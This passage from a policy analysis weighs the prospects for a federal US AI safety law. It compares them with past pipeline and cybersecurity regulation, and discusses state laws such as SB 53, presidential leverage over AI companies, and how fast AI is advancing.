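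State laws give developers a reason to seek a federal law only if that law would replace the state ones. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state, so developers that dislike those choices have more to lose. State laws also make delay in Congress less of a problem for safety advocates, who already have some enforceable rules to defend.

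The federal government's leverage over AI companies probably makes a law less likely for now. Obama had little to threaten a pipeline company with in 2013, so he needed Congress. The Trump administration withdrew Anthropic's best models from the market without asking Congress. Companies therefore have a new reason to want a statute, with deadlines and appeals that would limit officials, but the president has a reason to prefer the present arrangement and can veto a bill.

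The pace of AI development is the hardest difference to judge. Thomas argues that a rule written for one generation of models may need substantial revision for the next, which gives cautious senators a defensible reason to wait. But waiting is also riskier than in 2012. Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules take effect after 18 months, which would have been quick for a cybersecurity regulation but which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait".

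Rapid progress may also bring an AI equivalent of the Colonial attack sooner, and the public might then demand rules within days. Frazier and Rozenshtein fear that such rules would be indiscriminate. TSA's first pipeline directives were somewhat indiscriminate, but TSA could correct them a year later without asking Congress. If Congress wrote similar details into an AI statute after a disaster, correcting them would normally take another 60 votes in the Senate.
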